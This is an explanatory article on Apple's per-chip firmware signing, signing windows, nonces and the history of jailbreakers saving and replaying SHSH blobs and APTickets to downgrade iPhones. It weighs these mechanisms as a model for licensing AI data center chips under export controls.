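# Apple's per-device firmware signing and signing windows, and their use as a model for AI chips

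## Why a valid signature does not stop a downgrade

Personalization is Apple's process of signing system software for one particular chip. Apple introduced it in 2009 with the iPhone 3GS, and it now covers iPhones, iPads and, on their default setting, Macs with Apple's own processors. Installing or updating the operating system requires a request to an Apple server. The server signs only the versions that Apple currently permits, and each signature works on only one chip, so Apple can withdraw a version after releasing it. Once the server stops signing iOS 3.0, for example, new installations of it should fail, even though the software is genuine and many people still have the file. The signing window is the period in which Apple will sign a given version for a given device model.

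AI chip smuggling is now large enough to undermine US export controls, the Georgetown research center CSET reported in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), and this is why people who want to govern those chips study Apple's system. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Washington think tank CNAS proposed that data center chips should stop working unless they have current firmware and a renewable, chip-specific license. The report named the iPhone among products that already enforce broadly similar rules in hardware. Apple has spent 17 years defending its system against owners who had the device in their hands and good reasons to beat it, roughly the position a chip smuggler would be in.

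### Firmware, hashes and signatures

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device's processor at power-on, loads the operating system and controls parts such as the cellular modem. iPhone users often use the word for the whole package that Apple ships for an installation, including the operating system, because the same checks cover all of it.

A device can check only whether firmware is exactly what the vendor released, not whether it is any good. That check requires a hash and a signature.

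A hash function takes a file of any length and computes a short number of fixed length, called a hash or digest. Jay Freeman (known online as saurik), the developer who ran Cydia, the main software store for modified iPhones, explained Apple's use of hashes in *Where did my iOS 6 TSS data go?* (2013). The function iPhones used at the time, SHA-1, produces a 160-bit digest even from a file of hundreds of megabytes. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different digest, and making a second file that matches a given digest is practically impossible, so the digest can stand in for the file. Apple calls the digest of a firmware component a measurement.

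Google's *Use Verified Boot* describes how Android phones do this check. For a small piece of the system, the phone loads all of it into memory, computes its hash and compares that with the expected value. If the two differ, Android does not start. A large file system will not fit in memory, so the phone uses a tree of hashes with a single root value and checks the data as it reads it.

That leaves the question of where the expected value comes from. An attacker who can swap the firmware can probably swap a number sitting next to it as well. Public-key signatures close this gap. The vendor holds a private key, which it keeps secret, and builds the matching public key into every device. To sign a file the vendor computes its digest and transforms the digest with the private key; Freeman describes this as encrypting the hash so that anyone with the public key can decrypt it and compare. Nobody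 without the private key can produce a signature that passes. The device's check comes down to one function:

verify(public key, file, signature) = yes or no

It has three inputs. Today's date is not among them, and neither is a list of versions with known holes.

### The boot chain

An iPhone runs this check several times each time it starts. The first code to run is in the Boot ROM, read-only memory that is written when the chip is made and can't be changed afterward. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the Boot ROM contains Apple's root public key and uses it to check the bootloader, iBoot, before letting it run. iBoot then checks and starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. iPhones with an A9 or older processor have an extra stage, the Low-Level Bootloader, between the Boot ROM and iBoot. The modem and the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that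 protects encryption keys and fingerprint data, each check their own software. If a stage fails its check, startup stops, and the owner has to connect the phone to a computer and restore it.

Nothing checks the Boot ROM. The device simply trusts it, which is why Apple (2026) calls it the hardware root of trust.

The chain verifies that every piece of code that runs came from Apple unaltered, but it doesn't verify that the code is free of bugs. Freeman called it unrealistic to assume that every step works correctly in a system as complex as the iPhone. A bug in a genuine copy of iBoot can let an attacker skip iBoot's check on the kernel and control what runs from then on.

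### Old versions keep their signatures

Suppose Apple signs and ships a version with a flaw in its bootloader, then signs and ships a fixed version a month later. The flawed version still passes the signature check, because the file, the signature and the key have not changed. Apple cannot take the signature back, because every download included a copy of it. Abandoning the key would be worse, because every good version that depends on it would also fail, and the copy of the root key in the Boot ROM stays there for the life of the chip.

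In a downgrade attack, an attacker installs an older, validly signed version to exploit a flaw that later versions fix. Freeman adds that after taking control on the old version, the attacker may be able to upgrade to a newer one and keep that control. Even an attacker who cannot upgrade may already have done enough damage.

Security engineers treat this as a standard threat. *RFC 9124* (2022), an Internet Engineering Task Force document on firmware updates for small connected devices, lists "Old Firmware" as its first threat. Android engineers worry that an attacker could use a downgrade to make temporary control of a device permanent. The attacker exploits a flaw in the current kernel but would lose control at the next reboot. Before then, the attacker installs an older, weaker version of Android, reboots into it, and uses its flaws to install permanent malware, which can also block all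 further updates.

Apple's iOS 2 was signed but had no defense against downgrades, Freeman notes. Macs still offer signing without that protection as an option. Under a setting called Reduced Security, a Mac accepts what Apple calls a global signature, which works indefinitely on any Mac with that setting. The setting lets people run older versions of macOS, which in Apple's words "inevitably have unpatched vulnerabilities." iPhones and iPads do not support global signatures.

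### Why owners wanted to go back

The person trying to downgrade an iPhone has mostly been its owner, usually in order to jailbreak it. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* defines jailbreaking as unauthorized modification of iOS that bypasses its security features. Apple warns of malware, crashes and shorter battery life, and says it may refuse to service a modified phone. In *Caching Apple's Signature Server* (2009), however, Freeman argued that jailbreakers wanted to treat the phone as a computer they owned. He wrote, without giving a source, that more than 10 percent of iPhone users jailbreak. Some wanted programs that Apple had kept out of its App Store, such as Google Voice. The most popular packages in Cydia changed how existing software behaved, which no App Store program could do.

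A jailbreak depends on a software flaw, and Apple fixes flaws in newer versions. An owner who wants to jailbreak a device therefore wants an older version that still has a known flaw, at least until somebody finds a new flaw in the current version.

People also had reasons to downgrade that were unrelated to jailbreaking. App developers needed to test their programs on the earlier versions that some customers still ran. Updates can also break things, and Freeman asked readers to imagine an update ruining the e-mail or to-do list their business depends on, with Apple refusing to let them return to the version that worked. He urged even people who never meant to jailbreak to prepare for that.

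A signature check gives the same result whether a developer is putting an old version on a test phone or a spy is forcing a target's phone back to a vulnerable one, because the device receives the same file with the same valid signature. Any rule based only on the file and its signature that blocks the spy also blocks the developer.

### A counter on the device

Freeman says the most common remedy is for the device to compare version numbers or dates and reject software older than the software it would replace. An anti-rollback counter makes this rule harder to evade. The device stores a number that can only increase, and refuses any firmware with a lower number.

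For Android phones Google states the rule as an inequality. The device rejects an image unless

rollback_index[n] ≥ stored_rollback_index[n] for all n

where n runs over the parts of the system that have their own index. The index need not match the version number that customers see. Google raises it as engineers find and fix security flaws, so two releases with no security fix between them could share a value. The stored number has to sit in memory that an attacker cannot quietly rewrite. Anyone who can put an old value back has undone the protection.

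The vendor must also decide when to raise the firmware's rollback counter. MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogs attacks and defenses, describes two options in *MID 030*. If the counter rises as soon as an update succeeds, attackers have no time to roll the device back, but a user who receives a faulty update cannot return to the last good version unless the vendor repackages it under a new, higher number. If the counter rises only on command, once the vendor is satisfied that the new version works, both users and attackers can reinstall the old version until that command is given.

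### Asking the vendor every time

Apple went further than the usual rule. From iOS 3 on, every installation needed approval over the internet, at the time, for the specific version being installed. According to Freeman, Apple found that rule too weak because it lets owners keep a device on an old version for a long time, and because it lets someone with a long-neglected device upgrade to any version released in the meantime, when Apple wants them on the latest.

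Suppose a device runs version 5, its counter is at 5, and the vendor has since released versions 6 to 9. Version 7 has a serious flaw that version 8 fixed. The counter blocks versions 1 to 4 but allows 5 to 9, so the owner can install version 7 as an upgrade and exploit the flaw. If the vendor must approve each installation, it can allow only version 9.

| State of the device | Counter permits | Online check can permit only |
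|---|---|---|
| Runs 5, counter at 5 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 9 |
| Runs 9, counter not yet raised from 5 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 9 |
| Runs 9, counter at 9 | 9 | 9 |

The two methods have the same effect on a fully updated device with its counter raised, but they differ on devices that are behind on updates. Someone looking for an old flaw will collect those devices.

Freeman was inferring Apple's motives from outside the company, but Apple's own documentation gives nearly the same argument. Apple explains that a Mac that registers its security epoch as 1 will accept software from epoch 2 even when the current epoch is 5, because it has no information about newer firmware it has never encountered, whereas a signing server does. AI chips have the same problem. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, notes that chips last updated before a flawed release could use that release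 indefinitely.

The server also lets the vendor choose exactly which versions to allow, whereas a counter only sets a minimum. If version 9 turns out to have serious problems, the vendor can start signing version 8 again while still refusing version 7, without repackaging anything. But the owner with the broken e-mail can go back to an older version only if the vendor decides to allow it.

Neither method removes version 5 from a device whose owner leaves it alone. The online check happens at installation, and the boot chain keeps accepting the signature Apple granted then. If something goes wrong and the owner has to restore the device, version 5 can be reinstalled under the counter rule, but the owner gets version 9 under the online rule.

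*RFC 9124* lets firmware carry an expiration date, after which a device with a secure clock must reject it. This helps protect devices that have gone a long time without an update, but a device whose clock is wrong will accept an expired update as current. *RFC 9124* also says that the last release for a discontinued product should have no expiration date. For phones, it matters a good deal whether the attacker is an intruder on the network or the user. The device can guard against an intruder by showing the user the expiration date and asking for confirmation, but this is pointless if the user is the attacker, so *RFC 9124* suggests online confirmation for that case.

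Online approval prevents owners from updating without a connection to Apple, as the company acknowledges in *Secure software updates*. It also opens the way to a replay attack, in which someone saves a valid approval and presents it again after the server has stopped issuing it. In the example, the owner gets approval for version 7 while it is current and keeps a copy. Two years later, the vendor signs only version 9. The owner gives the device version 7 with the old approval, whose signature is still valid.

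The standard defense against replay is a nonce, a number meant for a single use. The device generates a new one for each request, the server includes it in what it signs, and the device rejects any response with the wrong number. In 2009, Freeman criticized Apple's new system for being open to replay, which he called a "beginner's attack." The system tied each approval to the chip's permanent identification number, which is the same at every request, so an old approval would still match.

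## How a device gets firmware signed for its own chip

Suppose the owner of an iPhone installs version 9 on a day when it is the only version Apple permits. The firmware package is identical for every phone of that model. Before the phone can start the new software, it needs a ticket, which is a signed block of a few kilobytes containing the phone's own chip number and a list of the exact software that chip may run. Apple issues the ticket in reply to a request.

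### The package

Apple ships the package for an installation from a computer as an .ipsw file, which is really a ZIP archive. It is commonly over 3 gigabytes, according to *Spitting Image*, an appendix on software images to a book about Apple's operating systems. Most of that is the operating system. The rest includes the bootloaders, the kernel, firmware for other processors on the chip, and a small temporary system that does the installing. Even the startup logo and the battery symbols are separate components with their own measurements. (Jailbreakers in the iOS 4 period replaced the Apple logo with a pineapple.)

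The package also contains a build manifest, which lists each component and its measurement, according to Freeman's *Where did my iOS 6 TSS data go?*. The manifest also gives the chip and board models that the package is for. The iPhone Wiki's *SHSH Protocol* says the manifest has separate lists for erasing a phone and for updating it in place. The iPhone Wiki was an encyclopedia by and for people who took iPhones apart. Its editors no longer update it, so its details need checking against newer sources.

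A phone that updates over the air downloads only the components it needs. It can get them from a nearby Mac that has kept a copy, but the Mac can't give it approval to install them.

### The request

The installer, which is the Finder or iTunes on a computer or the phone's own updater, copies the measurements from the build manifest into a request and adds the phone's ECID and a nonce. The ECID, short for Exclusive Chip Identification, is a 64-bit number unique to the processor, and Apple's *Glossary* says it is not secret. The nonce is the single-use number that Apple's 2009 system lacked.

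With invented values, and only three of the measurements, the request looks like this:

| Field in the request | Invented value | Where the program gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model | 9001 | Build manifest |
| Board model | 12 | Build manifest |
| ECID | 001A2B3C4D5E6F70 | The phone |
| Nonce | 7F3A…C2 | The phone |
| Production mode | true | The same for every phone on sale |
| Measurement of iBoot | 5D41…E8 | Build manifest |
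| Measurement of the kernel | 9B0E…17 | Build manifest |
| Measurement of the operating system | E27C…A4 | Build manifest |

The request goes to Apple's signing server, which outsiders call the Tatsu Signing Server, or TSS. According to The iPhone Wiki, the server rejects any request longer than 65,536 bytes. Apple therefore never receives the firmware from the person installing it, only the measurements.

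The request contains no password, no Apple account and no signature from the phone. The wiki describes it as unencrypted text. This still seems accurate, since the source code of *idevice 0.1.60*, an open-source library for communicating with iPhones, has the same server address and request type, without encryption.

So the server has no proof that a request comes from the phone it describes, and anyone who knows a phone's ECID can request a ticket for it. Apple can tolerate this because the ticket is useless on any other chip. *cryptex-image4* (2020), Apple's manual page for the special iPhones it provides to security researchers, adds that an attacker who knows only a device's identity cannot obtain a working ticket for it, because generating the nonce requires the device itself.

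### Approval or refusal

The server compares the measurements in the request with those of the versions it currently permits. If they match a permitted version, the server adds the ECID to the measurements and signs the result, according to Apple. The signed block also includes the nonce. The server cannot verify that a nonce is fresh, because only the phone has a record of the number it generated. An older version of the server apparently did not check whether the request included a nonce.

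If Apple had already withdrawn version 9, it would have replied with the error "This device isn't eligible for the requested build." It returns the same error for a build that never existed. A refusal leaves the phone unchanged, and the installer has no ticket to give it.

Approval usually depends on the device model and the version, but it can also depend on the individual chip. Apple made a limited number of research iPhones, and the server has a list of their ECIDs. According to Apple, the list lets the server approve requests for those phones that it would otherwise decline. The iPhone Wiki's *Tatsu Signing Server* also describes SpiderCab, an internal server reachable only from Apple's network, which signs test builds and old versions that the public server refuses. If that is right, Apple can still sign a version it has withdrawn.

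The phone in the example gets its approval. A simplified version of the ticket has these entries:

| Entry in the ticket | Invented value | What the phone compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model | 9001 | The model number in its hardware |
| Board model | 12 | The board number in its hardware |
| ECID | 001A2B3C4D5E6F70 | Its own ECID |
| Nonce | 7F3A…C2 | The nonce for this installation |
| Production mode | true | The mode set in its hardware |
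| iBoot | 5D41…E8 | The hash it computes from the iBoot file |
| Kernel | 9B0E…17 | The hash it computes from the kernel file |
| Operating system | E27C…A4 | The root hash of the system files |
| Signature and certificates | … | Apple's root public key |

The computer that relays these messages belongs to the owner, who may be the attacker. If the attacker puts a modified kernel's measurement in the request, the server finds no match and refuses. If the attacker sends an honest request and then loads the modified kernel, the phone computes a hash that differs from the one in the ticket. Apple will issue a ticket for a different phone's ECID, but this phone will reject it, and editing the ECID breaks the signature. The remaining attack is to replay an old ticket for this phone, in which only the nonce would fail to match.

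### From a signature per file to a ticket

In Apple's original 2009 system, the server signed each file in the package separately instead of issuing a ticket. Each file already had an Apple signature that was the same for every phone. The installer replaced it with a block of data containing the phone's ECID and a new signature. Jailbreakers called these blocks SHSH blobs. Freeman's best guess is that SHSH stands for "signature hash."

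A per-file signature had to cover both the file and the ECID, so the signed hash was different for every phone. Computing it from scratch would have required hashing hundreds of megabytes for each installation. Apple avoided this by using a property of SHA-1, which reads a file in 64-byte blocks and carries forward only a 160-bit running result and a count of the data so far. Anyone who has those two values can continue the hash with more data, without having the earlier part of the file.

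Apple therefore hashed each file once, left the hash unfinished, and put this partial digest in the build manifest. The installer sent it to the server, which added the ECID and completed the calculation:

SHA-1(file followed by ECID) = finish(partial digest, file length, ECID)

A partial digest takes up 28 bytes: 4 for the block size, 4 for the length of the file and 20 for the running result. In the sample request on The iPhone Wiki, a partial digest stands in for a bootloader of about 150,000 bytes. This works only if the ECID comes after the file. If the ECID came first, it would change the running result from the first block onward, and the whole file would have to be hashed again for every phone.

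These signatures were independent of one another. A kernel's signature covered that kernel and the ECID but did not specify which bootloader belonged with it.

With iOS 5, in 2011, Apple introduced the APTicket (Application Processor Ticket), a single block with one signature that contained the ECID, the chip and board models, the nonce and the digests of all the files. Because the ticket contained the ECID, it no longer had to go into each file. The installer could leave the files as Apple had shipped them, and an ordinary digest of the whole file was enough to identify each one.

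The change saved Apple a lot of computation. Freeman estimates that it cut the number of signatures by a factor of 10 to 20, which is consistent with the 18 components listed in the sample request on The iPhone Wiki. If 100 million phones installed a release with 18 components, signing each file separately would take 1.8 billion signatures, while signing one ticket per phone would take 100 million.

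Freeman's own service for saving Apple's approvals had trouble with the new format. When it requested tickets for iOS 6, it listed only the files that had partial digests, because no others mattered under the old system. Apple's server signed these shortened lists. The signatures were valid and the tickets passed the service's checks, but a phone could not start with them because some of the files it needed were missing from the list. The server had evidently checked that every listed file was permitted, but not that the list was complete.

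Phones that Apple had already sold could switch over only partly. Their Boot ROM could check only per-file signatures, so it kept checking the first bootloader that way, while the later stages used the ticket.

This split ended with the A7 processor in the iPhone 5s of 2013, Apple's first 64-bit phone chip. Its Boot ROM reads a new format, Image4, which Apple still uses. The iPhone Wiki's *IMG4 File Format* describes three possible parts of an Image4 file: a payload, which is the component itself; a manifest, which is the ticket; and restore info, which holds the nonce. Apple's packages contain only the payloads. The server later makes a ticket for a particular phone, and that one ticket covers all the payloads.

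| | SHSH blobs | APTicket | Image4 manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First used | 2009, iPhone 3GS | 2011, iOS 5 | 2013, A7 processor |
| What Apple signs | Each file together with the ECID | One list of all the files | One list of all the files |
| Nonce | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the Boot ROM checks | Per-file signature | Per-file signature | Ticket |

Tickets have since grown. The documentation for *img4-dump 3.1.0*, an open-source tool for examining these files, shows a recent ticket that covers 43 components with one 512-byte signature. Under the older per-file system, each installation of that release would have needed dozens of signatures.

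Image4 also places conditions on the certificates behind the signature. A certificate for personalized tickets has the condition "ECID must exist," and one for the global signatures that Macs can use has the condition "ECID must not exist." If a fault at Apple produced a ticket with no ECID, signed with a personalization key, it would look like approval for every phone of that model. Devices would still reject it, because the certificate does not allow its key to sign such a ticket. Apple also usually has a different certificate for each family of chips, so that someone who compromised one certificate could not sign for every family.

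### What the phone checks at each start

The ticket stays on the phone after installation. Each time the phone starts, it checks its software against this stored ticket without contacting Apple. *Spitting Image* shows the contents of one ticket from the phone's file system, which is about 5,500 bytes long.

The pseudonymous researcher amarioguy (2025), in *An analysis of iBoot’s Image4 parser*, worked out much of the sequence by disassembling the bootloaders of an iPhone 16 Pro Max and an M4 Max MacBook Pro. Together with the notes that Apple published in its own source code, this gives the following order for a recent phone:

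1. The Boot ROM follows the ticket's certificates back to Apple's root public key and verifies the signature.
2. It compares the chip model, the board model, the ECID and the other identifiers in the ticket with the values in the hardware.
3. It hashes the first bootloader and compares the result with the measurement in the ticket.
4. It stores a hash of the whole ticket in a hardware register and starts the bootloader.
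5. The bootloader hashes the ticket that comes with the next component and compares it with the stored hash. If they match, it only has to check that component's own measurement.

Step 5 saves time because later stages do not have to compare the ECID and the other identifiers again. It also fixes a weakness of the per-file signatures. An attacker who holds two genuine tickets for the same phone, for versions 7 and 9, cannot start one version's bootloader and then the other's kernel, because the second ticket will not match the stored hash. Apple calls this mix-n-match prevention. It is on by default, but Apple can exempt a ticket, and the phone then enforces all of that ticket's conditions again, including the nonce.

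The check extends to the operating system. Since iOS 15, the ticket has included the root hash of the sealed volume that holds the system files, so changing one of those files causes a mismatch. Each Mac also has a policy file, signed by its Secure Enclave, that records which system and security level the owner has chosen. At startup, the Mac checks that the ticket's hash matches the one in that file.

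During an installation, when software arrives from outside the phone, for instance over a USB cable, iBoot requests a nonce from the hardware, which generates a new one if it has not already done so. At an ordinary start, iBoot loads software from the phone's own storage and does not request a new nonce. The ticket contains only a hash of the nonce, and the installer has saved the original number alongside the ticket in the restore info. amarioguy reports that starting from local storage requires this saved number. If each restart required a new nonce, the old ticket would fail and the phone would need Apple's approval every time it was switched on.

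The iPhone Wiki's *APTicket* notes that a phone without a valid ticket goes into Recovery Mode and has to be connected to a computer. The owner then has to install whichever version Apple is signing at the time. *Spitting Image* warns readers not to touch the ticket file because damaging it can make them lose the old version they were trying to keep.

### Whether a ticket expires

None of these steps involves the date or Apple's current list of permitted versions. Apple does not state outright that a ticket never expires, but its documents strongly suggest this.

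The most direct evidence that devices don't check a ticket's age is in Apple's source code notes. Before trusting a component, Apple's software checks that the ticket comes from Apple, that the device satisfies the ticket's conditions, and that the component matches its measurement. The list of possible errors includes one for an invalid nonce but none for a ticket that is too old. Conditions in the certificates, as Apple describes them, can require only that a property exist, not exist, or have a specific value, so they can't express a deadline. amarioguy's list of what iBoot reads from the hardware before checking a ticket includes identifiers, a nonce and the previous ticket's hash, but no clock.

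According to Apple's security guide, a device requests its security policy from the signing server when it installs software, and code such as the Boot ROM evaluates the signed result at startup. By default, a Mac, like an iPhone, starts only software that was "the latest that was available at install time."

There is one check that resembles an anti-rollback counter. Each signing certificate has an epoch number, and so does each chip. The chip accepts a ticket only if

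certificate epoch ≥ chip epoch

A chip with a higher epoch therefore rejects every ticket signed under an older certificate, whatever version the ticket is for. But the check compares two numbers that do not change over time.

A device can end an approval by replacing its nonce, which invalidates every ticket that depends on the old one, even though the signature is still good. In another part of the source code, Apple describes nonces as governing "the lifetime of a personalization." For certain disk images that need their own approval, the device generates a new nonce at every restart, so the approval lasts only until the next restart. For the extra software packages on research iPhones, the nonce stays the same across restarts. Apple intended it to change after each software update, although the 2020 manual page lists a bug that prevented this. Apple thus has a working way to make approvals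 lapse, but does not use it to set a time after which an iPhone's operating system will no longer start.

When Apple withdraws a version, it blocks new installations but not devices already running it. In 2025, for example, Apple stopped approving iOS 18 for devices that can run iOS 26, so attempts to restore those devices to iOS 18 now fail. Phones already running iOS 18 still have their tickets and start as before. The renewable license that CNAS proposed for data center chips would have to do more, because it is meant to stop a chip that already has approved firmware and is working normally.

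## Saved signatures before the nonce, 2009 to 2011

Apple's first version of personalization, which came with the iPhone 3GS in June 2009, had no nonce. The only value specific to the phone was its unchanging ECID, so for a given file and a given phone the server was always signing the same thing:

signature = sign(file, ECID)

A signature that Apple issued for a phone in July 2009 would still pass that phone's check today, if the phone works. According to Freeman, Apple's replies sometimes also contained random data, apparently just for good measure. This data did not prevent replays, because the phone had not chosen it and had nothing to compare it with.

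As with the later tickets, anyone who knew a phone's ECID could request its signatures, but only while Apple was still signing that firmware version.

### One file, then the full set

Apple released iPhone OS 3.0 on June 17, 2009, according to The iPhone Wiki's *Firmware/iPhone/3.x*. On June 26, *GeoHot Says iPhone 3GS Owners Should Do This Now* (2009), on the Apple news site iClarified, relayed a warning from George Hotz, a jailbreak developer known online as geohot, that owners should collect their signatures before the next version came out. He had earlier suggested recording the USB traffic during a restore, but admitted that this was complicated, so he set up a website, purplera1n.com, to collect the signatures.

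The site returned a small file containing the phone's ECID and Apple's signature for iBSS, one component of version 3.0. iBSS is a form of the iBoot bootloader used during a restore, and the 3.0 copy had a known bug. An owner with the signature could load that copy even after Apple had fixed the bug, and use it to jailbreak the phone. The iPhone Wiki's *Jailbreak (S5L8920+)* lists the alternatives as finding a new iBoot exploit for every release, getting around the ECID check, or finding a suitable flaw in the Boot ROM.

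One signature was enough in principle, but iTunes needs signatures for the whole set of files to carry out a restore. Hotz's users therefore needed a special tool that could work with just one, and according to The iPhone Wiki's article *purplera1n*, nobody ever wrote it.

The iPhone Dev Team, a group of jailbreak developers, had a different stopgap. During a restore, iTunes wrote its signed copies of iBSS and a second bootloader file, iBEC, to a temporary folder. iClarified's *iPhone Dev-Team Asks 3GS Owners to Prepare for Jailbreak* (2009) reported on July 1 that the group asked owners to restore their phones and copy these files before iTunes deleted them. The group also told owners to check first that Apple had not released 3.1, because restoring after that could put the phone on 3.1, where the group's tool for using it with other carriers did not work.

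If the owner agreed, Cydia sent the phone's ECID to Freeman's server, which requested the full set of signatures that iTunes would need for a normal restore. Apple kept signing 3.0 until 3.1 came out, as an editor noted in The iPhone Wiki's *Talk:SHSH/2010* (2010). Apple released 3.1 on September 9, exactly 12 weeks after 3.0. Freeman says that Cydia began offering the service very near the end of that period, and one user on the MacRumors forum remembered first seeing it on September 8. Even so, over 50,000 iPhone 3GS units had a full set of 3.0 signatures on file when Freeman published *Caching Apple's Signature Server* in September. He ran out of time to collect signatures for 3.0.1, a small update from July, and had them for only a few phones.

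The cutoff confused people whose phones still ran the old version. In *IBSS IBEC capture*, the MacRumors user ninethirty asked whether it was too late to capture the files from a phone that had never been updated to 3.1. It was too late, because only Apple could issue new signatures for the restore files and it no longer signed 3.0. The phone would still start normally, but earlier signatures existed only if somebody had copied them during a previous restore.

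Signatures therefore had to be saved before anyone knew whether a version was worth saving. Freeman started collecting signatures for 3.1 immediately because of reports that it had its own exploitable flaw. He already had the ECIDs of the first group, so his server could request 3.1 signatures for phones that had stayed on 3.0. In a MacRumors thread started by psywzrd, *Make my life easier is back in Cydia*, one owner asked whether it was normal for a phone running 3.0 to have a 3.1 signature on file. Others were still waiting and saw a notice in Cydia that the queue was deep and they should check again the next day.

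### A server in Apple's place

Freeman built a server that imitated Apple's so that owners could use the saved sets. An owner could redirect iTunes to it with a small change to the computer's settings. If the server had the signatures for the requested version, it returned them. Otherwise, it passed the request to Apple and kept a copy of the reply. Neither iTunes nor the phone could detect the substitution from the signatures, because Apple had issued them.

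Replaying a saved signature restored the old operating system but not the old modem firmware. A phone that had been updated to 3.1 could return to 3.0, but the restore always ended in an error. Freeman believed this happened because the installer could not replace the modem's 3.1 firmware with the older version. The phone kept the newer modem firmware, for which nobody yet had a carrier unlock.

Freeman also published open-source code for a signing server, and other developers learned from it. The best-known tool that let owners save and replay signatures on their own computers was TinyUmbrella, by a developer called semaphore. The iPhone Wiki's *TinyUmbrella* dates its first release to September 17, 2009, under an earlier name. The tool saved signatures, even for phones that had never been jailbroken, and ran a local server that replayed them to iTunes. Owners who used it also had a copy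 of their signatures that did not depend on Freeman. When Cydia temporarily stopped accepting new users, iMore recommended TinyUmbrella instead.

In a 2010 guide on MacRumors, the user thelatinist urged everyone to save signatures, even people who did not jailbreak, partly because a phone that could still be jailbroken might sell for more. Thelatinist added that even a failed restore through Freeman's server was useful. If an owner requested a version that Apple had withdrawn, the restore failed, but the server now had the phone's ECID and would request signatures for the current version. One reader was not persuaded, saying he could not think of an actual case in which he would want to return to an older version.

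The archive grew quickly anyway. With iOS 4, in 2010, Apple extended a weaker form of the check to some older devices. Jailbreak tools could easily bypass it, according to iClarified's *Apple is Now Doing Soft SHSH Blob Checks* (2010), but Cydia began saving signatures for those devices too. At first Cydia asked permission with a button labeled "Make my life easier." The iPhone Wiki's *Cydia SHSH Server* records that from version 1.1 it saved all available signatures each time the owner opened it. Freeman eventually had tens of millions of ECIDs on file.

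### Why bulk requests were easy to stop

Each time Apple released a version, Freeman's servers tried to request signatures for every ECID in the database. There were hundreds of thousands of ECIDs for each server. With 20 million ECIDs and 100 servers, for example, each server would have to make 200,000 requests per release, while a family computer makes a handful. Even if each request looked exactly like one from iTunes, Apple could identify the servers by counting the requests from each address.

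Users had guessed as early as September 2009 that Apple might ban Freeman's addresses. On April 19, 2011, the developer chpwn announced on Twitter that Apple had blocked all of Amazon's cloud service, where Freeman's servers supposedly ran, and iClarified's *Apple Blocks Saurik's SHSH Servers* (2011) repeated the claim. Freeman soon replied that his proxy had never run on Amazon's cloud. He said a mistake in his own code had kept it from saving new signatures, and that he had fixed it. iDownloadBlog inserted his correction into the middle of an article that otherwise still blamed Apple. Weeks later, in *Cydia and SHSH issues*, a MacRumors thread started by Applejuiced, one user still blamed the block for missing signatures until another quoted Freeman's message.

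The report was wrong about that week, but what it described may have happened later. In *Where did my iOS 6 TSS data go?*, written in April 2013, Freeman said he had been unable to run either the proxy or the automatic saving for a couple of years because such an operation was so obvious to shut down. He did not say when or how Apple stopped him. Firmer evidence of a limit comes from 2015. TinyUmbrella's developer lengthened the pause between requests that year because Apple's "flood detection" would otherwise temporarily ban the user's address, according to iClarified's *New TinyUmbrella Beta Released, Upcoming Version to Get On-Device SHSH Fetching* (2015).

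Freeman responded by spreading the requests across users' phones. In his first design, which he called TSS@home, phones would have fetched signatures for one another. In the version he released, each phone's copy of Cydia asked Apple for that phone's own signatures and uploaded them to his archive. Apple then received a few requests from each of a very large number of ordinary connections.

Strangers were now filling the archive, and some might upload damaged or fake data. MuscleNerd, the developer of the jailbreak tool redsn0w, sketched a way to check each upload as an iPhone would at startup. Freeman's server ran that check on everything it stored.

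### Valid tickets that could not start a phone

Simple replay ended with iOS 5 in 2011, when Apple put a nonce in the new ticket. TinyUmbrella's developer had predicted this more than a year earlier, when he found a new field called APTicket and guessed that it would carry an expiration date. The MacRumors user -aggie- quoted Hotz's reaction, "guess someone at Apple finally read a book on security," in *Apple to Block SHSH Downgrade With Next iPhone*.

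Apple could not apply the fix retroactively. In June 2011, the iPhone Dev Team told owners that saved signatures for versions before 5.0 would still work. The Boot ROM in phones already on sale would go on accepting them. The MacRumors user "this is funah" posted the team's full announcement in *SHSH blob game changer in iOS5 dev team*.

Freeman expected his archive to become obsolete, but other developers had found ways to reuse some tickets despite the nonce and asked him to store those too. He knew little about the new format and relied on them to tell him what to save. According to iClarified's *Mistake Renders All of the APTickets Cydia Saved for iOS 6.x 'Useless'* (2013), he announced on April 9, 2013, that every ticket Cydia itself had requested for iOS 6.0 through 6.1.2 was unusable. These were the tickets with the shortened lists of files.

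All of them had passed MuscleNerd's check, which covered only the components listed in a ticket. A ticket that correctly listed 15 of a version's 18 components would pass.

The mistake went unnoticed for months because hardly anyone used Cydia's tickets. The developers of restore tools tested with tickets saved by their own programs, and those tickets were complete. Freeman had never used a ticket himself. Some owners tried Cydia's tickets and failed, but the rules for when a saved ticket would work were so complicated that they blamed themselves or assumed the tools needed an update.

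Owners also had little reason to try. Until February 2013 iOS 6 had no untethered jailbreak, meaning one that survives a restart, so jailbreakers who wanted to downgrade wanted iOS 5. Once the jailbreak arrived, owners who broke something could restore the current version with a new approval from Apple. They first needed saved tickets in March, when Apple released iOS 6.1.3, which fixed the flaws behind the jailbreak. By then Apple would not replace the bad tickets.

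The damage was limited because, by Freeman's calculation, 74.2 percent of Cydia's users had devices on which nobody knew how to reuse an iOS 6 ticket anyway. The others had an iPhone 3GS, an iPhone 4 or a fourth-generation iPod touch, whose Boot ROM had a flaw that let a tool read the working ticket back off the device. This helped only owners still running the version they wanted to keep. Those who had already upgraded needed a ticket saved by another program, such as redsn0w or TinyUmbrella. Tickets from those programs were unaffected, even if they were stored in Cydia's archive.

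An archived authorization is needed only after the issuer has stopped granting new ones, when nobody can repair a faulty one. Anyone who keeps such an archive therefore has to test it while the signing window is open, and checking signatures is not enough. The most convincing test is to start a real device with a ticket from the archive. An easier test is to compare the saved ticket's list of measurements with the list in a ticket that iTunes obtained for the same version. That comparison would have exposed Cydia's error on the day iOS 6 came out. MuscleNerd told Freeman that he had changed redsn0w so that a similar mismatch would show up before Apple stopped signing, probably on the first day.

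The test should be repeated whenever the format changes. Freeman had designed his archive for separate file signatures and added tickets later. According to The iPhone Wiki, his server still could not store tickets for 64-bit devices correctly in September 2016, three years after the first 64-bit iPhone.

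## The nonce and the ways it was made to repeat

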